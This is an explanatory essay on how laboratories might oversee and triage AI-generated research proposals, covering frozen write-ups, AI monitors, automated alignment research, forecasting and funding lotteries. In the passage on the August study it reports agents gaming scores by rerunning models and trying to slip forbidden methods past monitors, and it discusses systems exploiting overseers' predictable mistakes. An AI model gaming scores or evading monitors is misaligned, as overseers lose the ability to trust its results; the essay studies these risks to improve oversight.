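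In a small experiment on unfamiliar proposals, covering two problems, the researchers added an agent that could run a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning methods received novelty scores of 64 and 66, compared with 39 and 42 in ordinary runs, and did at least as well on the main score. In open-ended audits, the novel method was much better on one problem and worse on the other. Two problems are too few to establish a pattern.

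#### What the score left out

A method can produce a real improvement and still damage the model's other abilities. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions. But instruction-following still got worse on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, because a check with 200 questions could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Each drop could have been chance, but ten drops in a row would happen only about once in 1,000 times if rises and falls were equally likely and independent. A laboratory that grades by results should look for small losses that recur across projects, because a separate pass mark for each project will miss them.

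#### A write-up frozen before the result

The agents in the August study tried 1,601 methods, far too many for people to rerun. Chen and colleagues made the methods easier to check by requiring a short paper before each experiment:

1. The agent describes the method, the reasons for trying it, related work, the data and the training settings, but no results.
2. One AI monitor checks the code against the rules, which ban training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model.
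3. Another checks that the paper matches the code and omits nothing needed to repeat the experiment.
4. The system freezes the paper and ties the approval to that exact code, so any change requires a new approval.
5. A separate evaluator runs the tests, and the result appears beside the unchanged paper.

The agent cannot change its account of the method to fit the result. The procedure also combines the two kinds of oversight. The monitors check whether the experiment is honest and reproducible, and the score shows whether the idea works, so nobody has to believe in the idea before the agent tests it.

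A later review of the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model, hoping to score better by chance. In others, the agent tried to get forbidden methods past the monitors. One of the reruns reached the top three for its problem, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from detected cheating. The true rate may be higher, since the review could have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

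### When no trusted score exists

Many research problems have no trusted score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are most concerned about judging whether a new, more capable AI system is safe to use. Researchers can't safely give the system a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect tests and decide how much those tests show. The paper calls this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

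They argue that such research could contain serious errors even if the AI doing it has no wish to deceive anyone. Human research contains errors too, but they give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

1. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.
2. AI systems make mistakes that people would not make and so do not look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
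3. Agents that share training data and methods may share errors as well, so several studies can be wrong in the same way.
4. AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between studies become harder to trace.
5. Some arguments may be beyond human understanding, in which case reviewers cannot find the errors at all.

Suppose that 200 of an agent's 1,000 reports each contain an error, and reviewers can spot half of these errors. Training the agent on reviewers' approval removes 95 of the 100 visible errors and none of the hidden ones. That leaves 105 reports with errors, but reviewers now find errors in only 0.5% of reports, down from 10%, and may conclude that the agent is almost always right. If training also makes weak arguments more persuasive, the number of hidden errors could rise.

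Shared errors can have an equally large effect. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and ten studies each provide evidence of safety with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that the studies are worthless if it is. The risk is then about 5%, or about 50 times higher, even though no single study contains a mistake.

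Other sciences also contain hidden errors, but later experiments usually expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and experiments eventually helped to change their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such corrections may come too late in AI safety, because people could release a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment.

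They argue their case but do not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. They acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch. The April study partly supports their second reason, because the agents gamed the score in ways that no researcher had foreseen. But the researchers found tricks afterwards, with a score to help them.

Approval in advance has these problems too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a system trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. If overseers make predictable mistakes in judging a step, the system can learn to exploit them. Approving small steps helps only if people judge them more accurately than whole projects.

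### Research that can be checked like other science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about a large part of this research. In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear measurement improves | Raising a PGR |
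| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether MONA reduces reward hacking |
| Conceptual research | Thought and argument | Explaining how a future AI system might become dangerous |

Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is normal science. There may be no single score for judging it, but researchers can ask whether an explanation fits the data, then test its other predictions. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can observe a model's internal workings and repeat experiments as fast as computers can run them.

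Companies will want AI systems that do reliable research in medicine and engineering too, so Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into solving the evaluation problems that these fields share with alignment.

Carlsmith is much less confident about conceptual research. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future disagree persistently, and experiments rarely settle their disputes in time. But he thinks automated experiments could improve the evaluation of such work. For example, researchers could insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test whether it behaves well on harder ones they can still check, before relying on it for problems they cannot check.

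#### Where the two arguments conflict

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute that the final judgement that a system is safe rests partly on argument, and that a mistake there could do much more harm than a failed experiment elsewhere. They differ over how much reassurance the experimental work provides. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine experiments involve judgements, such as which bad behaviours to look for and what a test on a small model implies about a large one. Carlsmith accepts that results need interpreting, but replies that the interpretations often lead to predictions that researchers can test.

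Carlsmith's argument is stronger for claims that another experiment can check before anyone relies on them. In the April study, for example, the researchers tested whether the agents' methods would also work on mathematics and code, and found that one of the two failed. When no such experiment is possible, such as when researchers combine many results into a verdict on a new system, the argument of Bowkis and colleagues is stronger.

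Carlsmith's optimism also covers only research that people evaluate after seeing the results, not the choice of proposals in advance. The safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed on that choice barely more often than chance.

### Matching the oversight to the proposal

Whether to approve a proposal in advance or grade it by results depends on whether a trusted measurement exists, how much harm a failure would do, and whether people can understand the proposed step. It depends much less on how surprising the idea seems.

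| Proposal | Suitable oversight | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and contained, with a trusted score | Grade by result | The agent games the score |
| Expensive, with a trusted score | Approve the test in advance, then grade by result | Reviewers reject good ideas that they disbelieve |
| No trusted score, but each step is understandable | Approve one small step at a time | Steps look better than they are |
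| No trusted score, and nobody understands it | Hold back until part of it can be tested | A good idea waits or is lost |

Grading by results suits most strange proposals in the first row, because the laboratory does not need to settle the experts' doubts before running them. The laboratory should freeze the write-up before the experiment runs, keep the scoring system out of the agent's reach and confirm any success on new data. Somebody must still check in advance that the experiment is safe, since a good score cannot undo harm to outsiders.

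For an expensive test, the approver should judge whether the experiment would give a clear answer and whether its possible benefit justifies the cost. Requiring the approver to believe in the idea as well would bring back the losses that grading by results avoids.

Proposals in the last row are the hardest to accept on any grounds. For example, an AI system might argue, in terms nobody can follow, that a new training method will keep future models honest. Approval would mean little, because reviewers would be responding to how convincing the argument sounded, and no result would arrive in time to correct them. The laboratory can ask the system for a prediction that would be surprising if the argument were wrong, such as how a small model will behave after the same training. It can then treat that prediction like a proposal in the first row, with a frozen write-up and a score. A failed prediction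 is a reason to drop the proposal. If the prediction succeeds, it provides evidence only about small models, and the laboratory still has to judge whether larger ones will behave the same way.

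## A triage procedure worked through on an example

A laboratory with 200 AI proposals and money for 60 full tests needs one procedure that combines safety review, forecasts, cheap tests and experiments. The procedure below was pieced together from the available evidence. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Reviewers with no stake in the payoff refuse every proposal that could seriously harm outsiders or cause irreversible damage. They hold back any proposal whose hazards they cannot assess.
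2. Three experts and an outcome predictor each record a probability that the proposal will work, without seeing one another's forecasts.
3. Every remaining proposal gets a cheap test that could refute it. The forecasters may then revise their probabilities, but the laboratory also keeps the originals.
4. The laboratory allocates the 60 full tests: 30 to the highest-ranked proposals, 10 to those on which the experts and the predictor disagree most, and 20 to a random arm.
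5. A different team repeats each success in a new setting.
6. The laboratory compares the original forecasts with the results and updates each forecaster's record.

The laboratory should draw the random arm from everything that passes step 1, before anyone looks at the forecasts. If it picked its favourite 40 first, the draw would show only the success rate of the leftovers. The laboratory runs the 20 drawn proposals even if the cheap test counts against them, because otherwise it would not learn how many good ideas that test rejects. A proposal that cannot be carried out, for example because it needs a nonexistent dataset, counts as a failure without being tested.

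### What the 60 tests buy

Suppose the reviewers refuse six proposals and hold back four, and 10 of the remaining 190 would work. The random arm takes 20 proposals, including about one of those 10, which leaves nine good ideas among 170. If the cheap test passes 90% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones, about eight good ideas and 64 bad ones survive. The laboratory ranks these 72 by expected payoff per unit of cost. The table is based on an assumed ranking that puts five of the eight good ideas in the top 30, compared with about three for a random ranking.

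| Share of the budget | Tests | Working ideas, on average | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 30 | 5 | Useful results |
| Largest disagreements | 10 | 0.7 | Evidence about which forecaster to trust |
| Random arm | 20 | 1 | The success rate of all 190 proposals |

If the laboratory spent all 60 tests on the highest-ranked survivors, with a ranking of the same quality, it would find about eight working ideas instead of about seven. It therefore gives up roughly one success per round to learn how good its proposals and forecasters are. Besides the 60 full tests, it must also pay for 190 cheap tests and for repeating the successes. If a cheap test costs a tenth as much as a full one, the 190 cheap tests add the cost of 19 full tests.

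### A proposal that the reviewers refuse

Suppose one of the 200 proposals is to alter an animal virus so that it spreads between mammals, in order to prepare a vaccine in advance. According to the AI system, this could save a million lives. The reviewers still reject it at step 1, so it never reaches the cheap tests or the random arm.

The system may submit a safer version, such as a study of a viral fragment that cannot replicate. The reviewers then start the procedure again and ask whether publishing the result would help someone carry out the original plan. They should review related proposals together, because a dangerous project can be split into steps that each look harmless.

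This review is more important because the random arm can select an experiment that no expert believes in or understands. Seeing no hazard is not enough reason to approve an experiment if the reviewers do not know what it would do. The review will also block some safe experiments, and nobody will find out which, because nobody runs them. A second group can review a sample of the refusals to see how often it would have decided differently.

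### Forecasts recorded before the work starts

Social scientists already collect forecasts on a large scale. Researchers post planned studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, and other people predict the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024. These had received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a fairly good guide to the actual effect.

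Expertise in a study's field did not make forecasters more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. But people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. A laboratory should therefore average several forecasts, lower them if its forecasters have been too optimistic, and give more weight to people with good forecasting records than to specialists or confident people.

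These results are limited because researchers chose which studies to post, a third of the projects had no results yet, and forecasting the effect of a social programme is different from judging a strange physics design. The Social Science Prediction Platform now lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions, so later analyses should be more precise.

### Ten tests where the forecasters disagree

Suppose the experts give each of the 10 disputed proposals a 2% chance of working and the predictor gives each 20%. If none works, the results are about 7.6 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the predictor's. One success makes them about 1.6 times as probable under the predictor's forecasts, and two make them about 20 times as probable. Ten tests can therefore considerably change how much the laboratory trusts each forecaster, but a single result can change which one the evidence favors,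 so the laboratory should combine several rounds before relying on one forecaster.

The laboratory should choose which disputes to test by how much the result would help it decide whom to trust, not by the ratio between the forecasts. If two forecasters give an experiment a 0.01% and a 1% chance of success, their forecasts differ by a factor of 100, but the experiment would almost certainly fail and leave both forecasters' records nearly unchanged.

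#### When one supporter is enough

Some funders let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of a panel, a rule known as a golden ticket. In its Villum Experiment programme, the Danish Villum Foundation sends each anonymous application to three of 21 panel members. Each panel member may cast one decisive vote, which gives a proposal the highest priority for a grant of up to 2 million Danish kroner. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the US National Science Foundation's 2027 budget request lists golden tickets as an idea that a new office would study.

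A plausible argument for such schemes is that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so funders that average the scores are less likely to support them (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, *Choose Your Moments*, 2023). But the evidence on Villum's scheme comes largely from grantees' accounts, including the 24 interviews in Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*. These accounts do not show whether the decisive votes picked better projects than another rule would have.

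Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared selection rules using 10,625 papers that the conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Each rule selected extra papers equal to 10% of the number accepted that year. One rule took the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by favouring papers whose top score was far above the next highest, after adjusting for the average. Wang then measured the chosen papers' citations by other researchers within two years, as a percentile among that year's submissions.

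| Rule | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 points | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 points | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The average score was informative even among rejected papers, which supports giving half the budget to the highest-ranked proposals. Support from a single reviewer added no measurable information. One reason may be that such support was common, since 62% of the rejected papers had at least one score at or above the estimated acceptance level.

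Wang's test does not settle the case against golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket may use it more carefully than a reviewer giving a high score. Wang found citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and average citations are a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, the main reason for having golden tickets. The reviewers were also judging finished papers rather than proposed experiments. For now, though, a laboratory should not expect disputed proposals to succeed unusually often, and should value those 10 tests for what it can learn from them about its forecasters.

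### Twenty tests drawn by lot

Suppose one of the 20 randomly drawn proposals works. The observed success rate is 5%, but a sample this small is consistent with many true rates. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the same uniform prior that AutoDiscovery uses, one success and 19 failures give Beta(2, 20), with a mean of 2/22, or about 9%, and a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 24%. The mean is higher than 5% because the uniform prior gives a 90% success rate the same weight as a 5% one. If the laboratory instead starts from a broad rate of 2%, weighted as if it came from 50 tests, its estimate is 2.9%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 8%.

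The number of further tests it needs depends on the decision. If the true rate is near 5%, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / *n*).

Reducing the margin to 3 percentage points takes about 200 tests. Ten successes in 200 would give an interval of about 3% to 9%. The first round provides 20 tests, so the other 180 would take nine more rounds of the same size.

A laboratory with a break-even probability of 1% needs to know only whether the success rate is above 1%. After one success in 20, the probability that it is above 1% is 98% with the uniform prior and 85% with the prior based on a 2% rate. If the true rate is 5%, the random arm has a 36% chance of producing no successes, so a round without any is not a good reason to drop the AI system.

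False successes can badly distort such a small sample. If the full test wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas, the 19 bad ideas in the random arm will produce about one false success, which equals the number of real ones. The laboratory should therefore count a success only if it holds up when another team repeats the experiment.

The random arm takes even longer to show how often the cheap test rejects good ideas. If the test rejects 10% of good ideas and each round's random arm contains one good idea, the laboratory will see such a mistake about once every ten rounds.

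### Funders that draw lots

Several research funders already award some grants by lottery. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany came closest to directly comparing experts with chance. Its Experiment! programme gave grants of up to €120,000 for risky ideas. From 2017 a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, as Knoke describes in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. The foundation then put all the eligible proposals, including the jury's picks, into a drum and drew an equal number at random.

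In the final evaluation, 60% of projects in each group had produced publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that patents and career effects were also very similar. But if each group contained 80 projects, the margin of error on the difference in publication rates would be about 15 percentage points, so the evaluation could have missed a moderate advantage for the jury. Critics at a 2022 conference objected that scientific quality must remain the main criterion and that lotteries risk making funding arbitrary. The jury had already excluded proposals it considered unfit, so the result suggests only that its ranking of the remaining proposals added little.

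Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality review. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. The lottery may therefore have had more effect on who applied than on which applicants succeeded. The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research turned out.

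NERC (2025), Britain's funder of environmental science, found some evidence that its partial lottery was less biased than earlier schemes. The difference was small and depended heavily on which applications the draw picked. A lottery also cannot correct bias in the expert decisions that determine who enters it.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only to break ties. It tried this in a fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and has since allowed it in all its schemes. According to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, lots affected only 9 of 278 proposals in one March 2021 round.

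*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a more formal method for finding ties. A statistical model adjusts for strict and generous reviewers, then calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. A proposal with two rivals that have 80% and 30% chances of being better has an expected rank of 2.1. Only proposals whose uncertainty ranges overlap the funding line enter the lottery. For a medical panel with 14 proposals and money for seven, the method funds five, rejects five and draws lots among the other four for the last two places.

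Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, challenge the reasoning behind this method. They prove that a funder who fully trusts a probability model never needs a lottery to maximise expected benefit, because a lottery's expected benefit is an average over the selections it might make, and the best of those selections does at least as well. They instead justify lotteries as protection against the worst case when a funder trusts no probability model. The random arm has another justification, since it gives a fair estimate of the success rate even if the laboratory's forecasts are badly wrong.

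Austria's 1000 Ideas programme offers the best evidence on the outcomes of funding research by lottery. An international jury judges which anonymous proposals are fundable, and a lottery among those awards grants of €50,000 to €175,000. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that citations varied more between the programme's projects than between conventionally funded ones. It also reports that about a quarter of grantees said they had not achieved their original aims, though many of them still produced new methods or collaborations. The lottery may not be the only cause of the wider variation in citations, because the programme also differs from ordinary funding in keeping proposals anonymous and explicitly accepting failure.

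All these lotteries begin with expert review, so they provide no evidence about how often proposals that experts reject would succeed. The random arm includes those proposals too.

### Rules that shift the budget as results arrive

A fixed split ignores what the laboratory learns from its results. Adjusting the split as results come in is what statisticians call a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each play both earns money and provides information. For a laboratory, each machine is a kind of proposal. Suppose 6 of 40 familiar proposals have worked, and none of 5 strange ones have.

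Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses the next test in four steps:

1. Express the belief about each kind's success rate as a distribution. With uniform priors, these are Beta(7, 35) for familiar proposals and Beta(1, 6) for strange ones.
2. Draw one success rate at random from each distribution.
3. Test a proposal of the kind with the higher draw.
4. Update that kind's distribution with the result.

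The strange kind wins 36% of the draws because five failures leave its success rate very uncertain. If it keeps failing, it will win less often.

An upper confidence bound rule instead adds an uncertainty bonus to each kind's observed success rate and selects the kind with the highest total for testing. AutoDiscovery chooses branches of its search this way. With AutoDiscovery's formula and *C* set to 1, the familiar kind scores 0.15 + 0.44 = 0.59 and the strange kind 0 + 1.23 = 1.23. The rule would keep selecting strange proposals until 18 more had failed in a row. A laboratory with expensive tests would need a much smaller bonus.

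Both rules work well over many tests with quick results, but Fang and colleagues point out that results in biomedicine are sparse, delayed and noisy. If a laboratory has to start all 60 tests before any result arrives, the upper confidence bound rule assigns all 60 to the strange kind, because its scores don't change without new results. Thompson sampling does better, assigning about 21 to the strange kind. But if each test takes six months, the laboratory can update its estimates only about ten times in a five-year programme, and newer AI systems may make the early results irrelevant.

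These rules also distort the success rates they record. A kind of proposal that fails early through bad luck gets fewer tests, so its recorded rate stays too low. For expensive experiments, it is therefore simpler to fix the split within each round, adjust it between rounds, and always keep a random arm. The laboratory can shrink the random arm once it knows that arm's success rate well enough.

### Fixing the plan and repeating the successes

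In the example, about 53 of the 60 proposals tested do not work, and a 5% error rate would make about three of them look successful. If the test also finds all seven working ideas, the laboratory will have about 10 apparent successes, including the three false ones. An independent repeat with the same error rate would remove nearly all the false ones. The repeat should change something that is not supposed to affect whether the idea works, such as the cell line or the laboratory, but keep the same method and definition of success.

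Some journals fix a study's plan in advance through registered reports. They review the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agree to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. In sport and exercise science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found support for 54% of all hypotheses in registered reports and 79% in ordinary articles.

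Nobody assigned the format at random, so part of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. The format does not seem to make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than comparable papers and no less novel.

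A plan helps only if people follow it or report their changes. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain, of which only 15 fully followed the plans they had registered in advance. For AI proposals, a frozen write-up tied to the exact code prevents unreported changes, but in a physical laboratory somebody has to compare what the team did with the plan.

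### MELVIN's design in the procedure

MELVIN's ten-dimensional design would pass the harm review, since an optical bench poses no serious danger to outsiders. At step 2, Krenn would have given it a probability near zero and written down the nine-dimension limit as the reason. The quick test would be to calculate independently whether that limit applied.

After that calculation, the experts would raise their forecasts, and the design would probably rank among the top 30. If they had still disbelieved it but the predictor had given it a good chance, it could have received one of the 10 tests for disputed proposals. If the predictor had given it a low chance too, it could only have been tested through the random arm, which selects 20 of 190 proposals, or about 11%. So the procedure depends much more on Krenn giving a reason that others could check than on the random arm.

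The full test would be to build the design. A repeat in a new setting might resemble the later photonic chip in China, which a different team made using a related method and different equipment. Such experiments can take years, as the three-photon state did, so the laboratory should account for the time and resources each test needs instead of treating all 60 places as equal.

### Where the procedure fails

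The procedure cannot handle an experiment that would use the whole budget, such as building one of Urania's gravitational-wave detectors. No money would be left for a random arm, and one result would provide very little evidence about similar designs. With a uniform prior, one success in one test leaves a 95% interval of 16% to 99% for the success rate. The laboratory can still review the harm, collect forecasts and run independent calculations. It should then pay for the project in stages, starting with a prototype of the part that experts doubt most, and decide in advance which result would end it. The final decision will still rest largely on argument. Funders have mostly tried these schemes on small grants, so their experience offers little guidance for a project of this size.

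The procedure also fails when nobody can interpret the result. Suppose an AI system calculates a new quantity from brain recordings and predicts that it will rise after sleep. Another team confirms the rise, but nobody knows what the quantity represents, so nobody can estimate what the discovery is worth or choose a sensible next experiment.

One partial remedy is to score the AI's explanation by how much it improves forecasts of experimental results, as *Predictive Credit* (2026) does for explanations from AI research agents. If forecasters predict new sleep experiments better with the explanation than without it, it contains useful information even if people find it obscure. If their forecasts don't improve, the laboratory should record the effect as repeatable but unexplained and hold back expensive follow-up work.

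Some experiments produce results that cannot be scored as success or failure. The laboratory must keep these in the random arm, because the remaining proposals would not be a fair sample without them. If the arm yields one success, 15 failures and four unclear results, the success rate in the sample could be from 5% to 25%. With that many unclear results, the laboratory would learn more by defining success more precisely in the next round than by running more tests.
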